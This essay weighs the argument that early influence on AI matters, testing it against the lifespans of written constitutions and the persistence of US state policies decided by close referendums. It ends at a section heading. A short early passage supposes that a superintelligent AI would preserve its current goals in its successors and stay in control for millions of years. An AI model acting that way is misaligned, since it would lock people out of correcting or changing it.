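# How long founding institutions and values have lasted, and what that says about early influence on AI

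## The early-leverage argument and how history can test it

Early leverage is the idea that a given effort changes the long-run outcome more while institutions or technologies are still taking shape. The usual example is a constitution. A small convention settles the text within months, and people who never voted for it live under it for generations. Founding choices are decisions made at the start of an institution, doctrine or standard that later people inherit. Economists and historians study them for their own sake, and since the 2010s a small group of researchers has also used them to think about artificial intelligence.

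Their concern is suffering risk (s-risk), the risk of a future containing suffering on a scale far beyond any so far. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation devoted to the problem, gives the standard definition in *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016): "risks of events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts". The people who work on s-risk think that the AI transition, the period in which AI comes to do most of the work humans do now, including decision-making, may be an unusually important founding moment.

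### The argument step by step

The argument starts with the possibility that AI will let us settle space. The future could then hold vastly more minds than the present, and some of them might suffer. Lukas Gloor's *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2016) lists some ways this could happen: sentient AI workers whose makers do not care about them, simulations of evolution that replay millions of years of animal pain, and wars between spacefaring civilisations. Philosophers disagree about whether digital minds can suffer at all. Anthony DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* gives factory farming as a case where new technology did multiply suffering. The Industrial Revolution sped up economic growth, and one result was an industry that has killed at least 10 billion land animals a year since 1970 and was killing about 70 billion a year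 by 2020.

In *Open strategic questions for digital minds*, Lucius Caviola (2026) names three things that later systems and institutions might inherit: early model specifications (the documents in which a company sets out how its AI should behave), institutional arrangements, and commitments to particular values. A fairly small number of identifiable people are still deciding all three.

The argument also needs persistence, the effect of a past event or choice on outcomes long afterwards. Gloor expects the goals of a superintelligent AI to be much more stable than the values of any leader or the text of any charter. The reason, according to DiGiovanni, is that an AI that judges plans by its current goals will tend to make sure that its successors pursue the same goals. The result could be lock-in, an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely.

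The last step is that influence is easier to gain early. Oscar Delaney, in *Is AI welfare work puntable*, guesses that AI safety gets 50 to 100 times as much money as AI welfare, so a modest sum has a large effect. The first researchers in a field have an outsized effect on its methods and reputation. Companies may also resist welfare measures more once their AI earns more and the measures cost more. *Digital minds takeoff scenarios* adds that the subject is not yet partisan, and that humans may have less control over AI development later. Together, the steps imply that a dollar or an hour spent now prevents more suffering than one spent after the transition.

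Anyone who accepts the first step can still reject the conclusion. Delaney takes seriously the case for waiting, which is that early work on AI welfare would add little if humanity comes through the transition safely and then reflects for a long time, with AI help, before deciding what to do with the universe. He thinks this weakens the case for early work only a few-fold, because values might harden before any such reflection, or the reflection might never happen. He also warns that people know very little about AI welfare at present, so the norms they establish early may be bad ones, and early leverage can make bad norms last just as well as good ones.

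### How the argument uses history

Gloor's essay contains the clearest appeal to precedent. Gloor recommends influencing "levers" that keep responding to events long after their makers have gone, and gives as a first example an institution that lasts for decades or centuries. The US Constitution still matters more than two hundred years after it was drafted. The League of Nations failed to prevent the Second World War, but its founders contributed to the charter of its successor, the United Nations. Gloor then describes AI as "the ultimate lever".

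Yet a few lines later the same essay says that, in a future without advanced AI, the good that people achieve now will "dilute" as societies and their norms change or collapse. The two claims can be consistent if the Constitution serves as a lower bound. A written document has lasted two centuries, so a machine built to preserve its goals should last far longer. But this is a weaker use of history than it first appears, because it requires accepting that most of what people establish does not last.

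Other writers in the same circle see mainly change in the historical record. In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, Tomasik (2011) assumed, for the sake of a calculation, a 50% chance that forces without human compassion would end up controlling any settlement of space from Earth. He suspected the true chance was higher, given how many times one dominant power has replaced another. The Center for Reducing Suffering, another research group, notes that past totalitarian regimes were temporary and local, but warns that a stable global one may become possible.

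The most damaging historical example for the early-leverage argument comes from Tobias Baumann's *How can we influence the long-term future?* (2019). Baumann argues that an altruist in 1700 who somehow knew the industrial revolution was coming would still struggle to find a specific action that would change its result. Baumann put the chance of civilisation reaching a steady state within a thousand years at less than half, and suspected that people overrate the importance of their own generation. These views rested partly on doubt that advanced AI was near, which is harder to sustain in late 2026 than it was in 2019. In *Thoughts on longtermism*, from the same year, Baumann still judged long-term work worthwhile, because a steady state is at least plausible and would make present influence vastly larger. *Arguments for and against moral advocacy*, also by Baumann, describes a similar hope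 behind advocacy for animals or digital minds, that it will have a lasting influence on society or on whatever succeeds it.

In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research group that studies the AI transition, William MacAskill answers the objection that history has always kept changing. He compares history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably while the wheel spins and then settles in a slot. People in the past could not keep the future from changing because they died, could not determine their children's values, and could not build institutions that would reliably represent them after death. MacAskill thinks advanced AI could remove all of these limits.

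This may be right, but it weakens the appeal to precedent. If AI is so different from anything in the past that collapsed empires are no evidence against durable influence, then the US Constitution is not much evidence for it. The reply also does not help Baumann's altruist, who did not know what to do, because better ways of preserving a choice do not help anyone decide which choice to make. DiGiovanni answers that one need not foresee centuries of events, only which of several long-lasting states the world is about to enter and which of them is more prone to suffering. He admits that even this might be very hard.

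### Four questions to put to every case

MacAskill requires three things of an effect before it counts for the very long run. It must be path-dependent, it must last for a meaningful fraction of the life of civilisation, and it must predictably change how good the future is. For historical cases it helps to loosen the second requirement to decades or centuries and to split the third, because founders can fail to get what they wanted in two quite different ways. That gives four questions:

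1. Did the choice last?
2. Would things have differed without it?
3. Did what lasted match the founders' aims?
4. Could a person at the time have foreseen the effect?

The second question is about contingency, or how much an outcome would have differed if the early choice had been different. A related idea is path dependence. A process is path dependent if its outcome depends on earlier events that could have gone differently. A ball dropped into a bowl ends at the bottom wherever it starts, so its resting place does not depend on its path. But a ball dropped on a mountain ridge may end in either of two valleys, depending on a slight push at the top.

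An institution can do well on the first question and badly on the rest. Suppose that in 1820 a temperance society opens a reading room in a port town to keep sailors out of the taverns, and the reading room is still there two hundred years later. Two other societies had already rented premises on the same street for the same purpose, so the town would have had a reading room by 1822 anyway. The building now houses a members' club, which depends on income from its bar. The reading room survived only because a railway company later put a station next door and made the site valuable, which nobody in 1820 could have predicted. Judged by its age alone, the reading room is a great success, but it should give almost no encouragement to someone hoping to learn how to reduce suffering two centuries ahead.

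### Hazard rates and half-lives

"Lasting" needs a number. The hazard rate, *h*, is the chance that something still in existence ends in the next year. If it stays the same from year to year, the share of a group that survives for *t* years is

S(t) = (1 − h)^t

The half-life is the time it takes for half of the group to disappear. Setting S(t) to one half gives t = ln(0.5) / ln(1 − h). If a thousand charities are founded in the same year and each has a 1% chance of closing in any given year (h = 0.01), the half-life is about 69 years. About 366 remain after a century, and about 134 after two centuries.

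Real hazard rates change over time. If young institutions fail more often than old ones, the survival curve drops steeply and then flattens, so a single half-life will overstate how long young institutions last and understate how long old ones do. Researchers can also calculate a half-life for an effect instead of a group. For example, if the income gap between two regions shrinks by 1% of its remaining size each year, it also has a half-life of 69 years.

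The claims about AI go far beyond anything in the historical record. Gloor writes of an AI remaining in control for millions or even billions of years. Under the formula, a half-life of one million years requires a hazard rate of about seven in ten million per year, roughly 1/14,000 of the charities' rate.

### How a persistence study works

An institution can still affect the people who lived under it after it disappears, and over the past few decades economists have developed a method for detecting such effects. Jaime Sevilla's *Persistence* reviews seven studies that use this method, re-runs analyses from them, and gives a good description of how the method works.

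The researcher begins with a historical measure, which varies from place to place, and a modern outcome. In one of the seven studies, Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn (2013) took as their measure whether a population's ancestors farmed with the plough, and as their outcome the share of women in the labour force today. They suspected that plough farming had separated men's work from women's and that the separation outlived the farming. A regression then estimates how the two move together:

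outcome = a + b × exposure + c × controls + error

The controls are other features of each place, such as climate, that might explain both the exposure and the outcome. The number of interest is *b*. As a standardised effect, it is the number of standard deviations the outcome shifts when the historical cause shifts by one standard deviation. Sevilla's figure for the plough study is −0.32, which means that fewer women work now where people's ancestors used the plough more.

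That number alone proves little, because neighbouring places resemble each other in many ways (spatial autocorrelation), which can make unrelated variables look related. Adding controls doesn't always solve the problem either. If plough farming made some countries richer, and wealth affects women's work, then controlling for present wealth removes part of the effect under study.

A natural experiment is the better remedy. In a natural experiment, chance or an arbitrary rule, not the people studied, decided who was exposed to a cause. Some use a discontinuity, such as a border that an official drew across otherwise similar land, and the researcher compares villages just inside it with villages just outside. Where no such line exists, the researcher may look for an instrumental variable, which is something that influenced the exposure but could affect the modern outcome only through the exposure.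 For the plough, the instrument was the suitability of the land. The researcher first predicts plough use from land suitability alone, then checks whether predicted plough use correlates with women's work today. Data can show whether the instrument predicts the exposure well, but whether it affects the outcome by some other route is usually a matter of judgement, and critics often attack these studies on that point.

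Finally, researchers try to separate culture from place by studying the children of immigrants, who grow up under the same laws and in the same economy but whose parents came from places with different histories. If the old difference shows up among these children, their families brought at least part of its cause with them. Researchers cannot tell from this comparison whether parents passed it on through upbringing or genes.

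The plough study followed every step of the method, but Sevilla still rated its evidence for a lasting correlation as weak. Once he allowed for the number of outcomes the economists had tested, the margin of error around the estimate of −0.32 nearly doubled and the result was no longer statistically significant.

A successful persistence study answers the questions about lasting and contingency, but it reveals much less about aims and foresight. In the plough's case it reveals nothing about them, since nobody adopted the plough to influence women's employment many generations later. The method also depends on comparing places that were exposed to a founding choice with places that were not. If the choice spread to every country, a regression cannot detect its effect, however large.

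### Survivorship bias

Survivorship bias is the error of judging how long things last from those that are still here. The thousand charities show how large this error can be. All of them faced the same 1% risk every year, and on average they lasted about a century. The 134 that remained after two hundred years were lucky, and their risk in the next year is still 1%. A visitor who sees only those 134, each two centuries old, may well conclude that charities are remarkably durable and look for the reason in their founding documents.

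Gloor's examples are prone to this error, since the Constitution and the United Nations came to mind because they still operate. A researcher can avoid it by listing everything that people founded in the same period and following the whole list forward, including the failures. This requires deciding beforehand what counts as survival. The League of Nations lasted 26 years as an organisation, until it dissolved in 1946, but Gloor counts it among the precedents for lasting influence because of what the United Nations took over from it. Both descriptions are accurate, but a researcher who can choose between them after seeing the outcome can count almost any defunct institution as a survivor.

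## Written national constitutions

Gloor's appeal to the US Constitution relies on one example that survived. In *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007) compiled a nearly complete list of the constitutions that independent states had adopted since 1789, including those that failed, and tried to record how each one ended. By their figures, a typical constitution lasts less than two decades.

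### What counts as a constitution, and as its end

A document is on their list if it meets any of three conditions: the country explicitly calls it the constitution, fundamental law or basic law; its provisions make it the highest law; or it changes the basic pattern of authority by setting up or suspending an executive or a legislature. About 90% of the documents meet the first condition. The list omits the United Kingdom, as well as ordinary laws and court rulings, however important.

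A constitution ends when a government replaces it or formally suspends it. A change counts as a replacement if politicians make it without following the existing rules for amendment. South Korean politicians have rewritten most of their constitution several times, but they followed those rules, so the old constitution continued. The US Constitution counts as a replacement because the delegates who met in 1787 to revise the Articles of Confederation, the country's first constitution, disregarded their instructions and the procedure for amendment.

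The 2007 census contains 792 constitutional systems. Governments had replaced 518 of them and suspended another 82, which left 192 in force. A constitution counts as surviving until somebody formally abolishes it, even if everyone ignores it.

### The typical lifespan

About 7% of constitutions last less than two years. Half end within 18 years, and 19% are still in force after 50. These estimates account for constitutions that are still in force, whose final lifespans are unknown.

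The conclusion of the book that followed, *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), gives a predicted life expectancy of nineteen years, which fits the 2007 estimate. Cambridge University Press's description of the book wrongly gives the median as nine years, while a University of Illinois page has the same sentence with "nineteen". If the median were nine years and the hazard constant, only about 2% of constitutions would still be in force at age 50, far below the estimated 19%.

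In 1789 Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that every constitution, and most other laws, should expire after nineteen years. He had calculated from European life expectancies that most of the adults alive at a given moment would be dead by then, and he objected to their decisions binding the people who came after them. This objection to early influence is moral, so it applies even where founders can bind later generations. Elkins and colleagues disagree with Jefferson. They think long-lived constitutions help democracies function, although they offer only correlations as evidence.

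The mean lifespan of a constitution varies greatly by region. In the 2007 data it was 10.2 years in Africa, 12.4 in Latin America, 19 in Asia and 32 in Western Europe. Brian Christopher Jones (2025), in *Post-WWII Constitutional Downturn?*, gets 15 years for Latin America and the Caribbean and 43 for Western Europe and North America, partly because he counts the British constitution as running since 1689. Negretto (2011), in *Replacing and Amending Constitutions*, reports 28.7 years for Latin America and 76.6 for Western Europe. The averages depend on the method of counting, but in all three sources the European figure is between 2.5 and 3 times the Latin American one.

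Studies disagree on whether constitutions now last longer than they used to. Elkins and colleagues found that constitutions lasted an average of 21 years up to the First World War and 12 years since. Jones finds the opposite trend in many countries. For example, France's 13 constitutions before 1945 lasted about 12 years on average, and its two since then have averaged 39.5. Jones leaves out Africa, Asia and Eastern Europe, but has almost two more decades of data than Elkins and colleagues.

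Recent events look more like Jones's picture. The Comparative Constitutions Project's *Chronology of Constitutional Events v6 Out Now!* (April 2026) extends the three scholars' data through 2025. It adds 74 amendments but only four new constitutions, in Tunisia (2022), Gabon and Togo (2024) and Guinea (2025), whereas the 2007 census had about two amendments for each new constitution. It also records Syria's suspension of its constitution in 2025. The new entries are too few to establish a trend, and the project has already added Kazakhstan's 2026 constitution to its collection of texts.

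### How many reach a hundred

With a half-life of 19 years and a constant hazard, about 3.6% of constitutions would end each year, and the share still in force after a century would be

S(100) = 0.5^(100/19) ≈ 0.026

or 2.6%. Ginsburg and Melton (2014), in *Norway's Enduring Constitution*, counted 14 constitutions that had reached the age of 100, out of more than 900 written since 1789. That is about 1.5%, which seems to suggest that constitutions do even worse than the formula predicts.

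Comparing the 14 with all 900 is misleading, because most of the 900 never had the chance to reach 100 years. India's constitution, for example, dates from the 1940s and could not have been a century old in 2014. A constitution should be counted in the total only if it was written early enough to have reached 100. Mexico's constitution of 1917 and Liechtenstein's of 1921 have reached that age since 2014. The count of 14 is also generous in places. It includes Canada and New Zealand, which each have a collection of documents instead of a single text, and it combines the years before and after a gap from 1966 to 1983 in Argentina's constitution.

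The constitutions written between 1789 and 1814 give a fairer test. Eighteen independent states wrote 37 of them, and France was on its seventh by the end of 1814. Three of the 37 (the American, the Swedish and the Norwegian) lasted at least 100 years. That is 8%, or three times what the formula predicts. Sweden replaced its constitution in 1974, after 165 years, but the other two are still in force after more than two centuries. If the hazard were constant, only about one in 1,500 would last that long. The sample is small, but constitutions that survive their first decades last much longer than a constant hazard implies.

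The survival estimates also suggest that the risk falls with age. They imply an average hazard of about 3.8% a year up to age 18 and about 3.0% a year from then until 50. The 2007 curve has humps near ages 10 and 35. Zachary Elkins (2009), in *Are Constitutions like Marriage?*, quotes the book's later version, in which the hazard peaks at about 2.7% a year at age 15 and declines to about 2.0% by age 50. Those levels look too low, since a hazard that never exceeded 2.7% would mean a median life of at least 25 years, but both versions show an overall decline with age.

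Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton suggest that constitutions "crystallize" as people come to know and respect them. But the average risk of a constitution ending can fall with age even if no individual constitution becomes safer. Suppose a thousand constitutions in unstable countries each have a 6% chance of ending every year, and a thousand in stable countries each have a 1% chance. The average risk starts at 3.5% a year. After fifty years, about 45 constitutions remain in the unstable countries and about 605 in the stable ones, so the average risk has fallen to 1.3%. In that case, a constitution's great age is mainly a sign of a stable country, and its founders deserve less of the credit.

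### Why constitutions end

The 2007 paper's explanation centres on an executive, such as a president, who wants more power or more time in office than the constitution allows. Obeying the existing limits has greater disadvantages for the president during a war or an economic crisis. The president can accept the limits, change them legally through an amendment or a favourable court ruling, or get rid of the constitution. The choice depends on how much resistance the president expects and how hard the limits are to change legally.

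No outside power enforces a constitution, so citizens and officials have to do it themselves. Resistance is hard to organise because anyone who confronts the president alone will probably lose. A written text helps by giving everyone the same definition of a violation, so each person can expect others to object at the same time. This works only if people know the text and think it legitimate, so the three scholars expected open drafting and public approval to help a constitution last longer.

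Constitutions that limit presidents' terms have been replaced, amended or obeyed. Brazil's constitution of 1934 would have prevented President Getúlio Vargas from seeking re-election in 1938, but in 1937 he declared it void and issued another. Later presidents of Brazil, Argentina and Colombia who wanted to stay in office obtained amendments instead, and the constitutions survived. Mexico's single-term limit of 1917 has held.

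Elkins and colleagues estimated how events and design features changed the risk that a constitution would be replaced, using 571 replacements in 185 countries. A coup roughly doubled the risk in that year and the next two, and defeat in war raised it by about half. Where courts could review whether laws were constitutional, the risk was 43% lower. Publicly ratified constitutions tended to last longer in democracies but not in dictatorships. Long, detailed texts survived slightly longer than short ones, though the scholars had expected them to be more fragile. Ease of amendment had one of the largest effects. In their model, a constitution one standard deviation easier to amend than average has a 70% chance of lasting 50 years, compared with 13% for one that is one standard deviation harder to amend.

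The gap between 70% and 13% probably overstates what a drafter could achieve by choosing a different amendment rule, because countries were not randomly assigned flexible constitutions. Political factions that trust one another may be more willing to make amendment easy, and also less likely to overthrow the constitution. The measure of ease is an estimate from an earlier regression, and the final margins of error do not include the uncertainty in that estimate. Contiades and Fotiadou (2016), in *The Determinants of Constitutional Amendability*, note that other scholars have severely criticised the statistical methods of the 2009 book. Kyriacou and López Velásquez (2015), in *An Examination of the Long-Term Determinants of Constitutional Endurance*, extended the model and found that natural endowments, ethnic or genetic diversity and history, all outside a drafter's control, affected the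 risk of failure even after accounting for design.

### The flexibility paradox

If the finding about amendment is even roughly right, founders who want their choices to last face a problem. A constitution that is easy to amend lasts longer partly because later politicians can remove what they dislike without abolishing the whole document, so the founders' original provisions can disappear while the constitution stays in force.

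Norway is the clearest case of a constitution that has lasted while its content changed. An assembly at Eidsvoll wrote it in a hurry in 1814, when the country had been promised to Sweden and Swedish troops were returning from fighting Napoleon. It gave the vote to property holders and civil servants, required public officials to follow the Lutheran state religion, and barred Jews and Jesuits from the kingdom. Norwegians have since made 316 amendments, in 67 years. They admitted Jews in 1851 and Jesuits in 1956, and extended the vote to all men in 1898 and to all women in 1913, with some exceptions at first. Power passed from the king to a government that answers to parliament. By Ginsburg and Melton's measure of similarity, Norway's amended text is closer to constitutions from the 1990s and 2000s than to the old American, Dutch and Belgian ones. After their report, parliament added a human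 rights chapter in 2014. *Norway Human Rights and Judicial Review Constitutionalized* describes a later amendment that gave a formal basis to the courts' long-standing practice of reviewing laws.

The founders of 1814 would recognise the monarchy and the parliament, but amendments have removed much of what they wrote about who belonged to the nation and who could govern it. Many people today would call that an improvement. It is still weak evidence for the value of early influence, because amendment removes good provisions as easily as bad ones.

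Even the survival of Norway's 1814 constitution depended on people who had no part in writing it, and on events its drafters at Eidsvoll could not have foreseen. During the German occupation, King Haakon VII refused to recognise Vidkun Quisling's puppet government and told his cabinet he would abdicate if they advised him to recognise it. Ginsburg and Melton think that recognising it could have broken the continuity with 1814 and led to a new constitution after the war.

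A constitution's age can depend on whether a major revision counts as a new constitution. Ginsburg and Melton (2015), in *The Netherlands Constitution*, date the Dutch constitution to 1815. But amendments in 1848 changed 114 provisions and laid the basis of the modern system of government, and some scholars regard the result as a separate constitution, which would make it 33 years younger.

The United States seems to contradict the pattern, since its constitution is the oldest and among the hardest to amend. An amendment normally needs two thirds of both houses of Congress and three quarters of the states. Ginsburg and Melton treat the country as an exception, comparing it to Jeanne Calment, who lived to 122 despite smoking until she was 117, and they advise drafters to copy Norway instead. They think the American text has lasted only because judges updated it, which most countries' courts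 are unable or unwilling to do. Judges have filled in the details of a vague eighteenth-century document, although it never explicitly gives them the power to review laws. Its wording has changed much less than that of Norway's constitution, but its legal meaning has changed a great deal.

Some American founding choices have persisted in a stronger sense. Elkins and colleagues observe that the country's political life has "grown around" the constitution and adapted to its peculiar rules. This is the kind of path dependence the early-leverage argument relies on, but the American case is exceptional both for its age and for how it survived.

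### Clauses that forbid amendment

Founders can try to escape the paradox by making most of a constitution easy to change and a few provisions unamendable. Norway's drafters did so in 1814. Their article on amendment says that changes "must never, however, contradict the principles embodied in this Constitution" or alter its spirit. This approach later became popular, and Germany's post-war Basic Law is the best-known example.

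In Norway the clause did not prevent the transfer of power from king to parliament or the gradual separation of church and state. When a principle is broad enough to cover a whole constitution, later generations have to decide what it means, and Norwegians decided that these changes were compatible with the spirit of the 1814 constitution.

More specific clauses can also fail, because they forbid amendment but cannot stop people from replacing the constitution. Tunisia's 2014 constitution placed several provisions beyond amendment, but the country replaced it in 2022, so the protection lasted eight years. Fiji's 2013 constitution protects its immunity provisions in the same way, which shows that founders may use such clauses for their own safety as well as for high principles.

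The US Constitution contains two clauses that shield parts of it from amendment. One barred amendments that would restrict the slave trade before 1808. The other, still in force, says that no state may lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent. The equal vote has lasted, but it is hard to say whether the clause has made any difference. Any amendment needs the approval of three quarters of the states, so small states would have a good chance of blocking one that removed the equal vote anyway. Richard Albert argues in *America's Amoral Constitution* that no rule in the US Constitution is truly unamendable.

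### Amendment rules and amendment culture

Two of the three scholars later doubted how much the formal rule matters. In *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2014), Ginsburg and Melton argued that amendment rates depend more on a country's amendment culture than on the rule. They define amendment culture as "the set of shared attitudes about the desirability of amendment". They had no survey of these attitudes for every country, so they used the rate at which each country had amended its previous constitution. That rate predicted the amendment rate under the current constitution better than the amendment rule did.

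If they are right, founders have less control than the gap between 70% and 13% suggests, because writing an easy amendment procedure doesn't make later politicians willing to use it. Party politics also matters. Negretto points out that a strict rule became flexible in practice in Mexico while one party dominated, and that a flexible rule can become strict when many small parties have to agree, as in Ecuador.

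The evidence for amendment culture is weak, however. Countries often copy the old amendment rule into a new constitution, so similar amendment rates before and after may reflect the same rule instead of the same attitudes. Measuring culture by the rate under the previous constitution can also be misleading. *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* notes that American amendment culture is "fossilized" by this measure, because nobody ever amended the Articles of Confederation. But the Articles required every state to consent to an amendment, which is enough to explain why there were none. In *What Constitutes a Constitutional Amendment Culture?*, Tarabar and Young (2020) used separate indices of national culture for 54 countries and found more amendment in individualistic countries and in those more comfortable with uncertainty. Once they accounted for these traits, the rate under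 the previous constitution no longer reliably predicted the current rate.

### What survives a replacement

The contents of a constitution can outlast the document, because drafters often reuse the old text. Elkins and colleagues compared constitutions on 92 attributes and found that a new one correlates at 0.53 with the one it replaces, while a constitution amended during a year correlates at 0.98 with its earlier version. Replacement therefore discards far more than a typical round of amendment, but much of the old constitution remains.

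Some of the 0.53 overlap would exist even if drafters had never read their predecessors' work, because they also copy from other countries and constitutions written in the same era resemble one another.

Small amendments can add up to a replacement. If the text after each amending year had a correlation of 0.98 with the text before it, and these losses simply multiplied, the correlation with the original would fall to 0.53 after about 31 such years. That is the level between a new constitution and the one it replaced. Norway has amended its constitution in 67 different years. The calculation is rough, since Norwegian amendments tend to be small and some revisit the same clause, but it suggests that a constitution in continuous force for two centuries can end up further from its original text than a new one is from its predecessor.

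How long a constitution's text lasts can also be a poor guide to how long the system of government lasts. Only about half of transitions to democracy bring a new constitution within three years. Augusto Pinochet's regime in Chile commissioned the constitution of 1980 to make its authoritarian practices permanent, but Chileans kept the document when they returned to democracy and amended it heavily. By the 2007 count, the Dominican Republic had written 29 constitutions since 1844, more than any other country, but Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton describe its pattern of rule as consistently authoritarian.

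## Laws decided by close votes

Records of constitutions show how long the documents last, but not what a country would have done if its drafters had chosen differently. Ordinary laws allow a better comparison, because voters sometimes pass or reject a policy by a small margin.

In November 1930, Oregon voters approved a progressive state income tax with 52.49% of the vote, according to Ballotpedia's *Oregon Measure Nos. 316-317, Progressive Income Tax Referendum (1930)*. In 2023, the economist Zach Freitas-Groff gave the example that Oregon had an income tax and neighbouring Washington did not, a difference that seemed to go back to choices made almost a century earlier. This comparison is weak evidence because the two states may differ in many other ways, so he set out to learn whether the example was typical.

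Freitas-Groff's paper *Persistence in policy* (2023) follows more than 800 US state policies decided in close referendums since 1900. A referendum counts as close if the result fell within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing, usually 50%. Freitas-Groff checked whether each policy, or some version of it, was in force in later years. He estimates that winning the vote makes a policy over 40 percentage points more likely to be in force two decades later, and that the gap is still that large after four decades and after a century.

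Freitas-Groff wrote the paper as a doctoral student at Stanford and now assesses AI grants at Longview, a grantmaking organisation. He later added a simulation, but the OxTalks abstract for a January 2024 seminar has the same main estimate. No journal appears to have published the paper since.

### Why a close vote resembles an experiment

Comparing only close votes helps separate the effect of passing a policy from the effect of its popularity. Across all votes, the policies that passed were more popular on average than those that failed, so more of them would probably be in force decades later even if the vote itself had made no difference. But a proposal with 50.3% of the vote and one with 49.7% had nearly the same support, and bad weather or a late news story could have changed either result. If luck decided which proposals passed, the two groups should be alike on average in everything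 except the result, including things nobody measured, such as the strength of the lobbies on each side. Medical trials that assign patients to a drug at random rely on the same reasoning.

Economists call this method a regression discontinuity design. The effect of passing, *t* years after the vote, is

effect(t) = (share operative just above the threshold) − (share operative just below it)

The researcher fits a line or curve to the data on each side and measures the jump between them at the threshold. Popularity may make the lines slope upwards, but it changes smoothly, so it can't explain a jump.

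The method fails if someone can control which way a near-tie falls. In *Long-Term Consequences of Election Results*, Fowler and Hall (2015) use it to study American legislators and discuss critics who suspect such control in close elections. They cite a defence of the method which found that the suspicious patterns in the US House do not appear in the Senate or in state legislatures. Their own results held up in "donut" tests, which leave out the closest races, where any manipulation should be concentrated. A referendum campaign that could reliably tip a near-tie would cause the same problem for Freitas-Groff's study.

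### What the 40 points mean

A century after the vote, just under 80% of the policies that had narrowly passed were in place, compared with just under 40% of those that had narrowly failed. The votes' effect is the gap between these figures, so the first figure alone would greatly exaggerate it.

Suppose 200 proposals go to nearly tied votes, and 100 pass and 100 fail. Over the next century, legislators and voters repeal 20 of the policies that passed, leaving 80 in force. Supporters of the failed proposals try again, and by the end of the century 40 of those policies are in force too. Passing the initial vote therefore raises the chance that a policy is in force a century later from 40% to 80%, an effect of 40 percentage points. If supporters had instead got all 100 failed proposals adopted within ten years, and nobody had repealed anything, the effect after a century would be zero even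 though every policy that passed had survived.

The same figures give a rough estimate of how often the vote determined whether a policy existed a century later. If passing a policy never makes it less likely to exist a century later, about 40 of every 100 such proposals would be in force whichever way the vote went, about 20 would be absent either way, and the other 40 would depend on the vote. Backlash could make that assumption false, but Freitas-Groff found only slight signs that passing a policy provoked a reaction against it or led to a stronger version.

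### How the effect changes with time

Most of the decline comes early, because many failed proposals pass within a few years or decades. After that the gap levels off. Freitas-Groff estimates the effect's half-life at about 50 years. If the effect kept halving at that rate, the gap would be only 25 points after a century, but he finds a gap of about 40. The effect becomes more stable with age, as constitutions seem to.

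He also suggests that passing a policy adds at least 100 years, on average, to the time it is in force. This figure depends heavily on extrapolation. If the gap falls from 100 points to 50 in the first half-century and to 40 by the end of the second, and falls fastest at the start, passage adds at most about 60 years within the first century. The rest would have to come from later years, which nobody has observed for policies adopted since 1900. Even the estimate of the gap at 100 years can draw only on votes held before the mid-1920s.

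Sixty years is still much longer than the figure commonly used. Freitas-Groff reports that people who estimate the value of policy campaigns typically assume a win brings a policy forward by about five years, and he thinks 50 to 100 years would be more realistic.

A law can stay in force long after it has stopped mattering. Freitas-Groff checked for this by dropping policies that had arguably become obsolete, and the effect grew, because states often repeal obsolete laws.

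### Why the results last

Freitas-Groff rated the impact of each policy on a five-point scale and collected official forecasts of its effect on state finances. Neither measure predicted how long the effect of passing lasted, which suggests that the policies didn't last simply because many were too trivial to repeal. Results were also similar across topics and for policies from the political left and right.

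Freitas-Groff also found no evidence that policies last because voters come to support them after living with them, or because they create beneficiaries who defend them. How hard a state made it to get a proposal onto the ballot made little difference either. This is surprising because ease of amendment had one of the largest effects in the constitutional data.

The best-fitting explanation is salience, or how much attention people pay to an issue. A proposal tends to reach the ballot when interest in it is unusually high, and interest then drifts back towards its normal level, as unusual values tend to do. Few people will then spend time and money on repealing a policy that passed or reviving one that failed, so the result stands either way. Freitas-Groff writes in his abstract that many policies are in place or absent "for reasons unrelated to the electorate's current preferences". Stanford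 IRiSS's *Zach Freitas-Groff*, a summary of his dissertation, adds that many policies are therefore out of line with social welfare.

If this is right, policies that keep attracting attention should persist less, and they do. The effect of passing faded more for policies that directly affected more people and for those that had received more news coverage before the election season. The difference is modest, but it matters for anyone who wants lasting influence through law, because their most durable wins are likely to be on subjects the public soon forgets.

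Campaigners for animals or digital minds often hope that an early law will draw attention to their cause and change how people think about it. Freitas-Groff's results give little support to that hope, but he looked only at later versions of the same policy. He could see whether a ban on battery cages for hens led to a ban on larger cages, for example, but not whether it made voters more willing to protect other animals.

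The votes he studied were mostly on ordinary policy questions in states with working governments, and they still had effects decades later. This supports the claim that a choice can last because nobody reopens it. It gives less support to the claim that choices made while an institution is new are unusually influential, because the effects of a routine vote in a mature institution can apparently last just as long.

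### Votes that were not close

Findings from near-tied votes may not apply to policies that win easily. *Structural Extrapolation in Regression Discontinuity Designs with an Application to School Expenditure* (2025) raises this problem for local votes on school spending. Narrowly approved spending raised house prices, but the effect could differ in size or even direction where votes are decisive, because those places may differ from evenly divided ones. The result of a single vote probably has less lasting effect when a proposal is popular, because if 65% of voters want something, they will probably get it sooner or later.

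Freitas-Groff has three replies. The first uses states where a referendum needs a supermajority. If the threshold is 60%, for instance, proposals just above and just below it all have clear majority support, so comparing them shows how narrowly passing or failing affects a popular policy. The effects look broadly similar to those elsewhere. Failed proposals may be somewhat more likely to pass later, especially in the first decade, but the estimates are imprecise. The test is also imperfect because the supermajority rule makes later votes hard to win too.

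For his second reply, he built a simulation that held public support fixed and passed or rejected proposals at random. For proposals with more than 55% support, the effect after 100 years was about 25% smaller, which would reduce the main estimate from 40 points to about 30. The simulation relies on his model of how people decide to propose and repeal policies, so it shows what the salience explanation implies more than it tests that explanation.

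The third reply is that existing data on laws passed by state legislatures show similar persistence without relying on close votes. But this comparison uses states that adopted a policy when similar states had not, so it too may over-represent policies that could have gone either way.

He also studied legislation in Congress and referendums in other countries. The samples are much smaller and the follow-up is shorter, but the pattern is similar. In his case studies of Congress, however, failed proposals often passed later in a weaker form, and he found something similar for taxes. If a weaker version counts as the same policy, the long-run effect of the original vote may disappear. In such cases the vote decided how strong the policy would be, which matters for his example of Oregon's income tax.

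### Second attempts and new proposals

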